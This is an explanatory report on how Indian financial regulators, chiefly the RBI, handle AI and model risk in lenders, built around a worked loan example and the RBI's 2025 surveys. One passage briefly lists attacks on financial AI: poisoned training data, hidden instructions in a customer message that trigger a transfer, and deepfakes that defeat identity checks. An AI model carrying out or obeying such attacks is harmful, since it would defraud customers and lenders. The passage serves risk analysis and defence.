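# How India's financial regulators are approaching AI risk in banks and fintechs

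## India's financial regulators and the AI risks they deal with

India has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Banks, brokers and insurers that use AI are accountable for it to the regulators that license them, mostly under rules that are not specific to any technology. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, supervises banks and other lenders. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) supervises the securities markets, and the Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India (IRDAI) supervises insurance. Their work on AI runs from a reporting duty SEBI imposed in 2019 to guidance on model risk the RBI issued on 3 December 2026.

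### Who regulates whom

The RBI draws its powers over banks mainly from the Banking Regulation Act 1949. The Reserve Bank of India Act 1934 gives it power over non-banking financial companies (NBFCs), which lend or invest without being banks. The firms it licenses or registers and supervises are called its "regulated entities". EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) lists those under the December guidance: commercial banks (including foreign ones), small finance banks, payments banks, rural and urban co-operative banks, NBFCs of every size, companies that buy up bad loans, and credit bureaus. They range from banks with customers across the country to urban co-operative banks that may hold deposits of less than ₹100 crore (₹1 billion).

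SEBI regulates stock exchanges, brokers, depositories, mutual funds, portfolio managers, investment advisers and credit rating agencies. IRDAI licenses life, general and health insurers, as well as the people and firms that sell or service policies, such as agents, brokers, comparison websites and the administrators who process health claims. Pensions have a separate regulator. A single company can easily fall under more than one regulator. If a bank's app offers loans, mutual funds and insurance, a chatbot that answers questions about all three is subject to three regulators' rules.

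Fintechs do not fit neatly into this scheme. Some hold licences. A peer-to-peer lending platform is a kind of NBFC, and an online stockbroker registers with SEBI like any other broker. Many hold none, because the licence is for lending and they do not lend. For example, an NBFC might lend through a fintech's app and score borrowers with a model it bought from a vendor. The fintech finds the borrowers and collects their documents, which makes it a "lending service provider". Only the NBFC needs the RBI's licence, because the loan is on its books, so the RBI regulates the fintech and the vendor mainly through the NBFC.

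The RBI's *Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the report of its FREE-AI committee, notes that under the RBI's outsourcing guidelines a firm stays liable for any function it outsources. An NBFC that uses a vendor's model therefore has to obtain by contract whatever it needs to answer for the model, such as test results, access to records and warning of changes. How much it gets depends on its bargaining power, and a small NBFC buying from a large software company can't insist on much. The committee warned that firms may see too little of a vendor's internal controls to check the vendor properly, and even less of the vendor's subcontractors.

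### Which documents bind

The legal force of a regulator's document depends on the power under which it was issued, and its title is an unreliable guide. Acts of Parliament rank highest. SEBI and IRDAI make regulations under their own Acts, and these are published in the official gazette and go before Parliament. A firm that breaks them risks a fine or the loss of its registration. The RBI makes most of its rules through Directions, which it issues under its statutory powers and which are also binding. A "Master Direction" gathers the rules on one subject.

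Circulars differ in legal force. SEBI uses them to impose detailed duties under section 11 of the SEBI Act, and brokers must comply. Other circulars only explain existing rules or remind firms of them. To tell them apart, a compliance officer checks which power the regulator cites and whether the verb is "shall" or "should".

RBI guidance states what firms should do, but Directions prevail where the two conflict. The model risk guidance of December 2026 is one example. Departing from guidance is not in itself a breach of a Direction, but banks can't safely ignore it, because the RBI also inspects them and can ask why they did something else.

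Committee reports are not binding, so the FREE-AI committee's August 2025 recommendations take effect only where a regulator adopts them. Drafts and consultation papers show what a regulator is considering, sometimes long before it acts. The RBI published a draft on model risk in 2024 but did not issue the final guidance until December 2026.

### The kinds of AI in use

Much of the regulation uses the term "model", which is broader than "AI". A model is a system that turns data and assumptions into outputs used for decisions, whether or not it uses AI. For example, a spreadsheet that estimates loan losses is a model.

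In the simplest systems, people write the rules. A lender's program might reject any applicant who has missed a payment in the last 90 days. Because the program only follows its written rules and learns nothing, it is easy to explain but tedious to maintain. The RBI committee counted rule-based systems as AI, so a bank that "uses AI" by its definition may only be using a program like this.

In machine learning, the developer supplies past cases with their outcomes, and the program finds the pattern. For example, a credit model trained on thousands of old loans, some repaid and some not, finds which combinations of income, repayment history and other details went with default. By the 1990s, according to the committee, a machine learning system named Falcon was already screening two-thirds of the world's credit card transactions for fraud. In September 2026, an RBI deputy governor, S C Murmu,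 urged lenders to use AI and machine learning more to spot early signs that a borrower is in trouble (Times of Oman, *RBI Deputy Governor urges lenders to use AI, ML*, 2026).

Generative models produce new text, images or sound. Large language models, the best-known type, learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage plausibly. A bank can use one to answer customers' questions in Hindi or Tamil, or to summarise a long loan file.

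An agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal through a series of steps and operates other software to do so. The committee imagined an agent that would approach several lenders' AI systems for a small business, collect and compare their offers, and complete the loan. This would be a bigger change than a better chatbot because the software would make a commitment on someone's behalf.

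### What can go wrong

Model risk is the risk of harm from a model that is wrong, misused or out of date. The RBI committee traced errors to incomplete or unrepresentative data, flawed design, wrong weights and mistakes in implementation. A model that starts out accurate can also become inaccurate over time, which practitioners call drift. Suppose the NBFC prices its loans on the expectation that 4 borrowers in 100 will default, a figure the vendor's model derived from years of steady employment. Then export orders fall in Tiruppur, a knitwear town in Tamil Nadu, and the true default rate among similar applicants there rises to 7 in 100. Their scores don't change, so the app keeps approving them, and the NBFC discovers the problem months later, when borrowers stop paying their instalments.

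Opacity makes such errors harder to catch. A complex model, often called a "black box", may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that even its developers cannot summarize. Explainability is the degree to which people can state the main factors behind an output in understandable terms. In the loan example, when a rejected applicant in Nagpur asks why, the NBFC's complaints officer can see only a score of 580. The mathematics may be hard to interpret, which better analytical tools help with, or the vendor may be keeping its method secret, which the NBFC needs to address in its contract with the vendor.

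A model is biased if it treats some group systematically worse without good reason. The bias often comes from the data. If the vendor trained its model on salaried people in large cities, a farmer in Vidarbha who earns most of their income after the harvest may look unreliable during the rest of the year. Leaving out caste, religion and sex does not guarantee fairness, because a postcode or a type of phone can stand in for them. Regulating this is difficult because the same unconventional data can also help excluded people. The committee saw utility payments, phone use and tax filings as a way to lend to people with no credit history, but in the same report it worried that algorithmic bias would shut out those already outside the formal system. The same model can help some borrowers and shut out others, and only testing on the relevant groups can show whether it does.

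Generative models can hallucinate, meaning they state false information fluently and confidently. For example, a borrower might ask a lender's chatbot in Marathi whether there is a charge for repaying early, and the chatbot might say there is none when the loan agreement sets a 3% charge. The risk may well be greater in Indian languages than in English because general-purpose models learn mostly from English and Western material. A compliance team that tests only in English would miss any added risk.

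Data leakage is the exposure of personal or confidential information. In the simplest case, an employee pastes a customer's bank statements into a public chatbot to get a summary. An attacker who can query a credit model many times may also be able to reconstruct parts of the financial records it was trained on, or work out whether a particular person's data was among them. The committee listed both, along with attacks that aim to control a system rather than extract data from it: corrupted training data that makes a fraud detector miss fraud, hidden instructions in a customer's message that trigger a transfer, and deepfake video that defeats a bank's remote identity check.

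Some risks cannot be seen from inside any one firm. For example, many lenders may depend on the same few providers of models and cloud computing. If forty NBFCs use one vendor's scoring service and it fails, all forty stop approving loans at once, even though each may have judged its own reliance on the vendor acceptable. The committee added that relying on foreign providers for core financial models could expose the whole system.

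Firms can also act alike without sharing a provider. Lenders that train different models on similar credit bureau records will tend to reach similar conclusions. If defaults rose among delivery riders in Bengaluru, for example, each model would give riders lower scores and each lender would cut back. Riders who were counting on a new loan to repay an old one would then default too, and their defaults would enter the bureau's records and appear to confirm the models' predictions. The committee, drawing on work by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, described this as herding that can deepen booms and busts. It cited the 2010 "Flash Crash" in the United States, when automated trading helped erase nearly $1 trillion of market value within minutes. Those trading programs were crude compared with today's models, so the crash is evidence about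 speed and similarity more than about AI itself.

The committee based its concerns largely on mechanisms and possible cases rather than a record of failures in India, and it acknowledged that evidence of collusion between AI systems is currently limited. It also listed failure to adopt AI as a risk, arguing that banks may need AI to counter criminals who already use it and that people without access to credit stand to benefit from better models.

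### The general law

Outside the financial rulebooks, the government long held that existing law was sufficient for AI. The RBI committee agreed in August 2025, judging the Information Technology Act 2000, the criminal code and related rules sufficient for current risks. The official view changed in 2026. In July the IT ministry's top civil servant, S Krishnan, said it was probably time to consider separate legislation, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a paper on AI regulation within 30 days, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). The consultation paper, which would still be several steps short of a statute, was delayed. On 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper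 delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, with the Rules the government notified in November 2025, is the general law that bears most directly on AI in finance. The parties in the loan example roughly fit the Act's categories. The borrower is the "data principal". The NBFC, which decides why and how to use the borrower's data, is a "data fiduciary". The vendor is a "data processor" if it handles the data on the NBFC's behalf. The fintech may be a fiduciary or a processor, depending on which decisions it makes about the data.

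A fiduciary that relies on consent must explain in a clear, separate notice what it will use the data for. It must keep the data secure and tell people about breaches. Individuals can ask to see, correct or sometimes erase their data, and the firm has up to 90 days to respond, according to the government's explainer, PIB's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025). A firm that fails to keep reasonable safeguards faces a penalty of up to ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion). Section 8(3) is probably the most relevant clause for credit models. It requires a firm to ensure that personal data is complete, accurate and consistent if the firm is likely to use it for a decision affecting the person. The Act contains no general right to an explanation of an automated decision, and many of its duties do not apply to tracing the finances of someone who has defaulted on a loan.

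Hardly any of this was in force in December 2026. The commencement notification, in Mynd Solution's copy, brings the Act into force in three groups of sections. PIB called the notification of the Rules "full operationalisation" of the Act, but the same PIB document sets out an eighteen-month compliance period.

| Start | What begins | Effect on a lender |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Definitions, the Data Protection Board, the government's rule-making powers | No new duty towards borrowers |
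| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, the companies that will let people manage their consents in one place | None directly |
| 13 May 2027 | Notice and consent, security, breach reports, individual rights, most of the Board's powers, penalties | The main duties begin |

The November 2026 date comes from the ministry's release, as quoted in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026). The May 2027 date follows from the same count. In *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules*, lawyers at Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas count from 14 November 2025 and arrive at dates one day later.

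The Data Protection Board of India, which is to enforce the Act, has been set up in law and should have four members. As of 14 November 2026 the government had not finalised any appointments, an official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Until May 2027, a borrower whose bank details leak from a scoring vendor must rely on older law, chiefly section 43A of the Information Technology Act, which entitles people to compensation when a company's negligent security over sensitive personal data causes them loss. Section 43A lapses when the new duties begin. The RBI's own rules on lending and outsourcing apply throughout.

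## The general RBI rules that applied to AI up to 2024

By the end of 2024 the RBI had issued no general rules on AI, but lenders that used AI credit models already had to follow its rules on IT outsourcing, IT governance and cybersecurity, digital lending and customer service. The RBI committee called this approach "technology agnostic", meaning that a lender has the same duties to its borrowers whether a loan officer, a spreadsheet or a machine learning model assesses the application.

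The RBI has since replaced most of these documents. In November 2025 it merged more than 9,000 regulatory circulars into 238 Master Directions. On 31 July 2026 it merged another 628 circulars, administered by its supervision department, into 64, as it announced in *Reserve Bank of India issues Consolidated Supervisory Directions* (2026). It did both on an "as is" basis, so the duties that applied in 2024 are usually unchanged.

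| Subject | In force at the end of 2024 | In force for NBFCs in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IT outsourcing | Master Direction of April 2023 | Outsourcing Directions of November 2025 |
| IT governance and security | Master Direction of November 2023 | Cybersecurity and technology Directions of July 2026 |
| Digital lending | Guidelines of September 2022 | Credit facilities Directions of November 2025, which took over from the Digital Lending Directions of May 2025 |

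### IT outsourcing and IT governance

The RBI's *Master Direction on Outsourcing of Information Technology Services* (2023) keeps a lender's board and senior managers ultimately responsible for material IT work that the lender outsources. The contract must secure access to the supplier's records, logs and premises, and the right to audit the supplier and its subcontractors. Work is "material" if its disruption could significantly hurt the lender's business, or if a leak of customer data could seriously affect customers. A service that scores every applicant would normally meet both tests.

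The RBI's *Managing Risks in Outsourcing* Directions for NBFCs (2025) now set out these duties. An NBFC has to report a cyber incident at an IT supplier to the RBI within six hours of the supplier detecting it. Lenders that use the same supplier may audit it jointly. If forty NBFCs rely on one scoring service, a joint audit may be the only way they can afford to examine it. The audit would cover the vendor's performance, risk management and legal compliance, but it could still find no fault with a vendor whose model misjudges borrowers in a particular place, such as Tiruppur.

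The RBI's *Master Direction on Information Technology Governance, Risk, Controls and Assurance Practices* (2023), in force from April 2024, covered a lender's own systems. Any application that could affect critical or sensitive information had to keep an audit trail detailed enough to help settle a dispute. A new application offered as a business product had to go through product approval and quality assurance. Lenders also had to obtain the source code of critical applications from their vendors or, failing that, use an arrangement such as escrow, in which a third party holds the code in case the vendor fails.

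The source code rule suits conventional software, whose code contains its logic, better than AI. Most of a machine learning model's logic is in numerical weights learned from past loans, so an NBFC that held only the code could not reproduce the model's scores. An NBFC that also held the weights could keep the model running but still could not explain the scores.

An NBFC's duties depend heavily on its size, although even the smallest could rent the same scoring model as a large bank. The 2023 governance rules left out NBFCs in the "base layer", the RBI's lowest regulatory class. The RBI's *Cybersecurity, Technology: Risk, Resilience and Assurance Framework* Directions (2026) include them, with lighter duties. A base-layer NBFC with assets below ₹500 crore (₹5 billion) mainly needs basic security: passwords, defined user roles, backups and a second person to approve what the first has entered.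 One with assets of ₹500 crore or more needs audit trails and a committee that oversees IT strategy and outsourcing.

### The loan example, step by step

A single loan application can illustrate the rules. Suppose the applicant in Nagpur is a tailor who uses the fintech's app to apply for ₹60,000 to buy a second sewing machine. The vendor's model produces the score of 580, and the NBFC turns the application down.

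The fintech collects the data, but the NBFC must make sure it does so properly. Under the *Reserve Bank of India (Digital Lending) Directions, 2025*, the app may collect only what it needs, and only with the tailor's explicit prior consent, which must be recorded. It must not access the phone's contact list, call logs, files or photographs. It may use the camera, microphone or location once, for sign-up and identity checks. The fintech may store only basic details such as a name and address. Anyone passing personal information to a third party, such as the vendor, also needs the tailor's consent, unless the law requires the sharing.

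These limits date from the RBI's earlier digital lending instructions and were aimed at abusive loan apps, but they also restrict the data lenders can use to train credit models. The RBI committee saw promise in unconventional data, including phone use, yet lending apps can't access the call log, one of the more obvious sources of information about phone use.

The vendor's model calculates the tailor's score. The NBFC has to obtain the information needed to judge the tailor's creditworthiness, including at least age, occupation and income. The digital lending rules don't list permitted inputs or set an accuracy standard for the model.

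The RBI does not allow a non-banking financial company (NBFC) to outsource "decision-making functions", such as sanctioning loans, to companies outside its own group. If an NBFC's system automatically rejects everyone whom a vendor's model scores below 600, the NBFC has formally made the decision, because it chose the cut-off. But it exercises little judgement if nobody there knows what separates a score of 580 from 600. It exercises even less if the vendor updates the model and a rejected applicant's score rises to 610, so that the same person now gets the loan although the NBFC has changed nothing. The outsourcing Directions set no minimum for how much of its own judgement a lender must apply.

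The fintech may promise to cover part of the NBFC's losses if borrowers default, which gives the NBFC less reason to care how good the scores are. The RBI therefore requires proper credit appraisal whether or not there is a guarantee.

**Complaints.** Both the NBFC and the fintech must name an officer to handle complaints, but the responsibility stays with the NBFC. If the NBFC rejects the tailor's complaint, gives an unsatisfactory reply or fails to reply within 30 days, the tailor can go to the RBI's ombudsman. The complaint provisions don't specify what the reply must contain, so an NBFC could answer on time that the score was too low.

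The NBFC also answers to the RBI for the fintech. The *Reserve Bank of India (Non-Banking Financial Companies – Credit Facilities) Directions, 2025* make the NBFC "fully responsible and liable for all acts and omissions" of the fintech. The outsourcing contract must also let the RBI inspect the fintech and its books. Whether the RBI can inspect the vendor in the same way is harder to determine and depends on how the NBFC obtained the model.

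The RBI added two requirements to its digital lending rules in 2025. First, the NBFC must register the fintech's app on an RBI portal, and its compliance officer must certify that the app follows the rules. The RBI publishes the list of apps automatically without verifying the entries, so a listing shows only that a lender has vouched for the app. The second requirement, which is probably the closest the digital lending rules come to regulating an algorithm directly, applies where an app works with several lenders. The fintech must treat similar borrowers consistently when it matches them to offers, and must document the matching method and any change to it.

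### What a lender has to keep for an audit

The committee wrote that lenders that judge creditworthiness from a borrower's economic profile have a duty to do so in an auditable way. It thought the RBI could apply this duty to AI, so that credit models would not be black boxes.

The committee worked from the September 2022 guidelines. Mondaq's *Rewriting the rules of digital lending* records that the RBI repealed them in May 2025, which was three months before the committee reported. The current rule requires the lender to obtain the borrower's details and keep "the same" on record "for audit purposes". Its wording is identical in the May 2025 Directions and the RBI's credit facilities Directions for NBFCs. Read literally, it covers the information but not the reasoning.

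An auditor who opens the tailor's file finds an age, an occupation, an income of ₹22,000 a month and a score of 580. To check the score, the auditor would also need to know which version of the model produced it, what other data went in, and which factors lowered it. The general IT rules on audit trails may capture some of this, such as when the system ran and who changed a setting, but even a complete log of events can fail to explain the score. The RBI could read the duty more broadly when it inspects, as the committee evidently wanted, but a lender that kept only the tailor's details would have a decent argument that it had complied.

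### When a vendor's model counts as outsourcing

The committee said that, under the outsourcing rules, a lender that uses a third party's AI model within its own operations is not outsourcing, and its ordinary internal governance applies. The committee did count it as outsourcing when a contractor uses AI to deliver a service the lender has outsourced. It added that outsourcing agreements at the time did not explicitly cover AI-specific governance, risk, accountability or confidentiality.

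The idea behind this is sensible, since a bank that buys accounting software has not outsourced its accounts. The RBI's IT outsourcing rules have excluded software acquired "on a licence or subscription basis" since 2023. The fintech in the loan example, however, is clearly doing outsourced work. If it uses AI to read bank statements or detect forged payslips, the NBFC has outsourced work that involves AI. The RBI expressly treats partnerships with fintechs that offer co-branded products as financial outsourcing.

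The vendor is much harder to classify. If the NBFC's own staff run the model on its own servers, the committee's answer, that the NBFC has bought a tool, works. But if the NBFC sends each applicant's data to the vendor's servers and gets back a score, the vendor holds the borrowers' data, runs the system and decides when to update it. The RBI defines outsourcing as the continuing use of a third party for activities the NBFC would normally undertake itself, which include assessing borrowers. Its list of IT outsourcing also includes cloud computing, and its examples of cloud computing include software that a client uses on the provider's infrastructure. However, the same Directions exclude subscription software, so the vendor could argue that its service isn't outsourcing because the NBFC pays a subscription.

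The vendor could also be a lending service provider under the digital lending rules. Such a provider is the lender's agent, and its work can include "services incidental to underwriting and pricing". A vendor that scores every application for the NBFC might qualify, but one that only sells software does not. If the fintech hired the vendor and passed the score on to the NBFC, the vendor is the fintech's subcontractor and the NBFC should have approved its use.

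So the tailor could get the same 580 from the same model under several different sets of duties. The NBFC is answerable for the loan in every case, but its power to check the model, and the RBI's, depends on the arrangement. If it is material outsourcing, the contract must give the NBFC access to relevant records and a right of audit, and must let the RBI inspect the vendor. If it is a purchase, the NBFC has to rely on whatever rights it negotiated. Under the RBI's 2023 governance rules, larger NBFCs also had to assess vendors outside the outsourcing rules for matters such as concentration, conflicts of interest, data protection and continuity of service, but those rules did not guarantee that the NBFCs or the RBI could examine the model.

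The committee's distinction therefore works for a model that the NBFC runs itself and for a contractor that happens to use AI, but it does not work well for a model supplied as an online service. It may also give vendors that want to avoid inspection a reason to call their services licences.

### The gaps the committee found

The committee went through seven sets of RBI rules and suggested additions to each. Most are short.

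| Rules | What the committee suggested adding |
|---|---|
| Outsourcing of financial services | Contract clauses on AI risks such as bias; disclosure of AI use by vendors and their subcontractors |
| Cybersecurity framework for banks (2016) | Attacks on models in risk assessments; procedures for AI-related incidents |
| Digital lending (2022) | Telling borrowers that AI helped assess them; fairness audits as part of checks on lending service providers |
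| Customer service in banks (2015) | Telling customers when they are dealing with AI; a way to contest AI-driven decisions |
| Fraud risk management (2024) | Encouragement to use AI to detect fraud; regular tests of those models for accuracy and bias |
| IT governance (2023) | Access controls for autonomous AI |
| IT outsourcing (2023) | Disclosure of AI use by service providers; AI-specific risk assessments before hiring them |

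The committee found that the existing rules covered AI partly and by implication. The cybersecurity rules, for example, already required lenders to control access and look for weaknesses. A lender could extend those duties to corrupted training data, but the committee thought the rules covered such attacks only "in a limited way". A security team that protects every server could still miss false repayment records that a fraudster has fed into the training data.

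The committee thought the existing customer service principles would apply to AI. It said it was "desirable" for lenders to let customers challenge AI decisions and ask for clarification. That would help the tailor more than anything else in the table, because it concerns the content of the answer as well as its timing. However, the committee proposed adding it to a circular for banks, and the tailor applied to an NBFC.

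The fairness audits have a similar problem. The committee placed them among the checks a lender makes on its lending service providers, which in the loan example means the fintech. But the vendor built the model, and by the committee's reasoning, a model that the NBFC bought and runs itself is not outsourced. An NBFC could therefore audit the fintech for fairness and find nothing wrong without ever testing the model that produced the score.

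The committee suggested regular accuracy tests for fraud models but not for credit models, where an error can affect who gets a loan and at what price. It did not claim that its list was complete, and it thought the RBI might need to issue comprehensive guidance on how the existing rules apply to AI and what they lack. The RBI had already drafted guidance on credit models.

### The August 2024 draft on credit models

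On 5 August 2024 the RBI published a draft circular, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit*, for public comment until 4 September. The RBI's earlier guidance was a chapter on credit risk models in its October 2002 Guidance Note on Credit Risk Management, which the draft would have repealed. The draft was stricter in form because it cited the RBI's statutory powers and so would have been binding.

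The draft was addressed to banks, co-operative banks, NBFCs and the large public financial institutions. It applied to any quantitative method that turns data into an output for credit decisions, including choosing and scoring borrowers, pricing loans, and estimating losses and capital. The draft does not mention AI, but its definition covers a vendor's AI model as well as a spreadsheet. It would not have covered a customer service chatbot or a system that detects stolen cards.

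A lender's board would have had to approve a policy for the whole life of its models, and the lender would have had to keep an inventory of them. The board's risk committee, or another committee the board chose, would have had to approve each model before use and "any subsequent changes in their inputs or assumptions". This is reasonable for a scorecard that changes every few years. But if the vendor retrains its model every month, the NBFC's directors might have to approve changes to one product twelve times a year, depending on whether new training data counts as a change in inputs, which the draft left unclear.

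Validation was the most important part. People independent of a model's development and selection would have had to validate it before the lender used it, again after material changes, and at least once a year. They would have reviewed its assumptions and data, looked for bias, and back-tested it by comparing its past predictions with what borrowers actually did. In the Tiruppur case, a back-test would have compared the predicted 4 defaults in 100 with the actual 7. An annual test might have come months too late for some of the loans, but the NBFC would have been required to do it. The risk committee would have received the results, measured against benchmarks in the lender's own policy.

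The draft also required a model's outcomes to be "consistent, unbiased, explainable and verifiable", without defining these terms. A validator could test consistency fairly easily, but two competent validators might disagree about whether a vendor's list of the five most influential factors makes a score of 580 explainable.

The RBI's approach to vendors' models was simpler than the one the committee took a year later. The same principles applied whether the lender built a model, bought it or obtained it through a lending partner, and the lender was accountable for the outcomes. The contract had to provide enough technical documentation for a reasonable understanding of the model's design, configuration and operation. It also had to let the RBI, or outside experts the RBI hired, evaluate the model. Nobody would have needed to decide whether a vendor's scoring service was a licence or an outsourced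 service. Small NBFCs would still have had to persuade large vendors to sign, but they could have told them that the RBI required these terms.

The circular was to take effect within three months of its final issue, and existing models were to be validated within six. The RBI never issued it in that form, most likely because the draft's scope was too narrow, though this is an inference. On 6 December 2024, three months after comments closed, the RBI announced the committee that would examine AI across the whole of finance, and a rule for credit models alone must have begun to seem incomplete. The document that replaced the 2002 chapter in December 2026 covers models well beyond credit, but it is guidance, whereas the draft would have been binding.

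## What the RBI's 2025 surveys found about AI use

The FREE-AI committee needed to know how much AI Indian lenders were using before it made recommendations, so it drew on two surveys that the RBI ran in the first half of 2025.

The RBI's Department of Supervision sent a short questionnaire on AI use, technical infrastructure and governance to 612 supervised firms between February and May. They included banks of various types, NBFCs, companies that buy bad loans, and the large public financial institutions, and together they held close to 90% of the sector's assets. The FinTech Department questioned 76 firms in more depth between January and May, mainly banks and NBFCs, and also surveyed some fintechs and technology companies. Its staff then interviewed the chief technology or digital officers of 55 of the 76. These interviews are more useful for understanding why firms do or don't use AI,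 though the larger survey gives a better estimate of how many do.

### How many firms use AI

Of the 612 firms, 127 were using or developing AI, or 20.8%. The share varied widely by type of firm.

| Type of firm | Using or developing AI |
|---|---|
| All 612 firms | 20.8% (127) |
| NBFCs (171 surveyed) | 27% (about 46) |
| Urban co-operative banks with deposits of ₹100 crore to ₹10,000 crore | Below 10% |
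| The smallest class of urban co-operative banks, mostly with deposits up to ₹100 crore | None |
| Companies that buy up bad loans | None |

If about 46 of the users were NBFCs, nearly all of the other 81 or so must have been banks. Larger public and private banks used AI more, though mostly as simple rule-based systems or early trials of advanced ones.

The RBI attributed the gap between large and small firms to limited capacity, a weak business case and the cost of infrastructure. Much of the cost of AI is the same regardless of firm size. A bank with 50 million customers can spread the cost of a chatbot over millions of calls, whereas a small co-operative bank might save one clerk a few hours a week. The firms also named a shortage of skilled people, poor data, too little computing power and legal uncertainty as obstacles. Outside the large banks and NBFCs, most wanted a quick return,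 and some worried that what they bought would soon be obsolete. Smaller firms asked for cheap, secure places to experiment, and the committee took up this request in its proposals.

An earlier study in the RBI's Bulletin also linked bank size to AI adoption. Goel, Raut and colleagues estimated adoption by text mining, which treats what banks write about AI as a sign of how much they use it. They found that private banks led and that a bank's assets and capital ratio influenced the rate of adoption.

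The 20.8% figure depends heavily on the definition of adoption. The RBI counted a firm as an adopter if it had deployed or was developing AI for at least one use, and simple rule-based systems qualified. A lender with one such system counts the same as a bank with forty machine learning models. The RBI Bulletin has cited reports that nearly 70% of Indian banking, financial services and insurance organisations had an enterprise-level AI strategy in the 2024 financial year. That share is much higher, but it measures strategies, which are much easier to produce than working systems.

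The definition could also miss some users. In the loan example, the NBFC has not built any AI and its model runs on a vendor's servers, so whoever fills in the questionnaire could honestly answer that the NBFC has deployed nothing. The survey would then count it as a non-user, even though every loan it makes depends on a machine learning score.

The sample also doesn't represent all firms. The RBI chose firms that hold most of the assets, which is sensible for a supervisor concerned with financial stability. But India has well over a thousand urban co-operative banks and several thousand NBFCs, and the survey left out most of them, mainly small ones. The share of all firms that use AI is therefore probably well below 20.8%. The share of customers who deal with a firm that uses AI is probably far above that figure, because the users include the biggest banks.

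### What they use it for

The RBI counted 583 AI applications in production or under development. Four uses made up about half of them.

| Use | Share of applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 15.6% | 91 |
| Credit underwriting | 13.7% | 80 |
| Sales and marketing | 11.8% | 69 |
| Cybersecurity | 10.6% | 62 |

The committee wrote that these functions "typically involved lower risks". That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives out branch opening hours or a model that predicts which customers might want a credit card, but it is hard to accept for underwriting, where a wrong score can keep a tailor from buying a sewing machine and earning income from it. The underwriting category, however, includes both machine learning models that score applicants for personal loans and credit cards and software that only extracts data from loan documents. The RBI did not publish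 separate figures for the two, so the survey can't show how many credit scoring models Indian lenders run, which is probably the number a supervisor would most want.

The cybersecurity applications were mostly bought from outside vendors. In a later RBI survey, about 93% of respondents depended partly or substantially on third parties for cybersecurity functions, according to Outlook Money's *AI-Enabled Cyber Threats Seen As Biggest Risk In The Next 12 Months*, which covers the RBI's Financial Stability Report of June 2026. Only a small fraction called their own preparedness for AI-enabled attacks "mature".

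Most firms preferred rule-based systems and moderately complex machine learning. They told the RBI that simpler models were easier to install alongside old software, and easier to control and explain. Among the 76 firms in the in-depth survey, 67% (about 51) were exploring at least one use of generative AI, but the interviews showed that most of these uses were experiments, such as a chatbot for staff. The firms were reluctant to let generative AI provide financial services to customers because of sensitive data, bias and the difficulty of explaining its output.

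### What safeguards the users had

The RBI also asked about safeguards and reported the results as percentages. The counts below assume that these are all percentages of the 127 firms that reported using AI.

| Safeguard | Share | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining of models | 37% | 47 |
| Checks for bias and fairness | 35% | 44 |
| A human in the loop | 28% | 36 |
| Monitoring for drift | 21% | 27 |
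| Audit logs | 18% | 23 |
| Interpretation tools | 15% | 19 |
| Real-time performance monitoring | 14% | 18 |
| Regular audits | 14% | 18 |
| Procedures to reduce bias | 10% | 13 |

Interpretation tools estimate how much each factor contributed to an output. The RBI named two, SHAP and LIME. SHAP assigns each input a value for its effect on the prediction. Suppose the average applicant scores 640. For the tailor, SHAP might show that having no previous loans took off 45 points, a low income took off 25 and regular phone payments added 10, which leaves 580. LIME builds a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases close to the tailor's. Either tool would help the NBFC's complaints officer explain the score. Neither shows that the score is right, and both usually require running the model many times on altered inputs, which a vendor may not allow.

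The figure for audit logs is surprisingly low, given that the RBI's 2023 IT governance rules already required audit trails for important applications. Some of the 127 firms may have had no AI systems running yet, since the RBI counted projects in development. Others may have kept ordinary system logs without considering them AI audit logs. But these explanations are unlikely to account for all of the roughly 104 firms that did not report keeping logs.

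Since 47 firms retrained their models periodically and only 27 monitored them for drift, at least 20 were retraining without checking whether the existing model had become less accurate. If the vendor in the loan example retrains every January and defaults in Tiruppur start rising in March, the NBFC will lend at the wrong price for ten months unless someone compares predicted with actual defaults. The new model may then reflect the change without anyone at the NBFC learning that the old one had failed.

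Bias checks were among the most common safeguards, but the RBI found that firms ran them only during development. A model can pass a fairness test on the applicants its developers had in mind and then perform badly after deployment on others, such as farmers in Vidarbha.

The firms reported their own practices to the department that supervises them, which gave them a reason to sound careful. The percentages also count firms, not models, so a bank that logs one system out of ten could presumably answer yes. Both facts suggest that actual practice was weaker than the table shows. But some of the low figures are less worrying, because a lender that uses only written rules doesn't need SHAP to explain them and can't retrain them. A fairer measure would be what share of the firms with live machine learning models for credit had each safeguard, but the RBI did not publish that.

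Governance was similarly limited. Only about a third of respondents, mainly large public and private banks, had any board-level framework for overseeing AI, and about a quarter had formal processes for handling AI incidents or failures. Most had no dedicated policy on training data, and most could not trace where that data came from or how it had changed. Some said they had added AI risks to their existing product approval and risk management processes, which may well be enough for a bank that uses AI only for a single chatbot.

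The RBI reported that 85% of respondents to the in-depth survey, or 68 of them, saw a need for a regulatory framework. These figures are inconsistent, because 68 out of a sample of 76 is 89%, but support was high either way. In the interviews, firms asked for guidance on issues such as privacy, bias, the use of external language models and cross-border data transfers. They also wanted requirements to be proportionate to risk.

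### Newer figures from 2026

Telecom Live's *AI adoption in Indian financial services still nascent* reports that the government's Economic Survey for 2025-26 still cited the 2025 survey's 21% figure a year later, describing it as the share of institutions implementing or building AI for their "core operations". The RBI's measure was broader, since a single experimental chatbot was enough for an institution to be counted.

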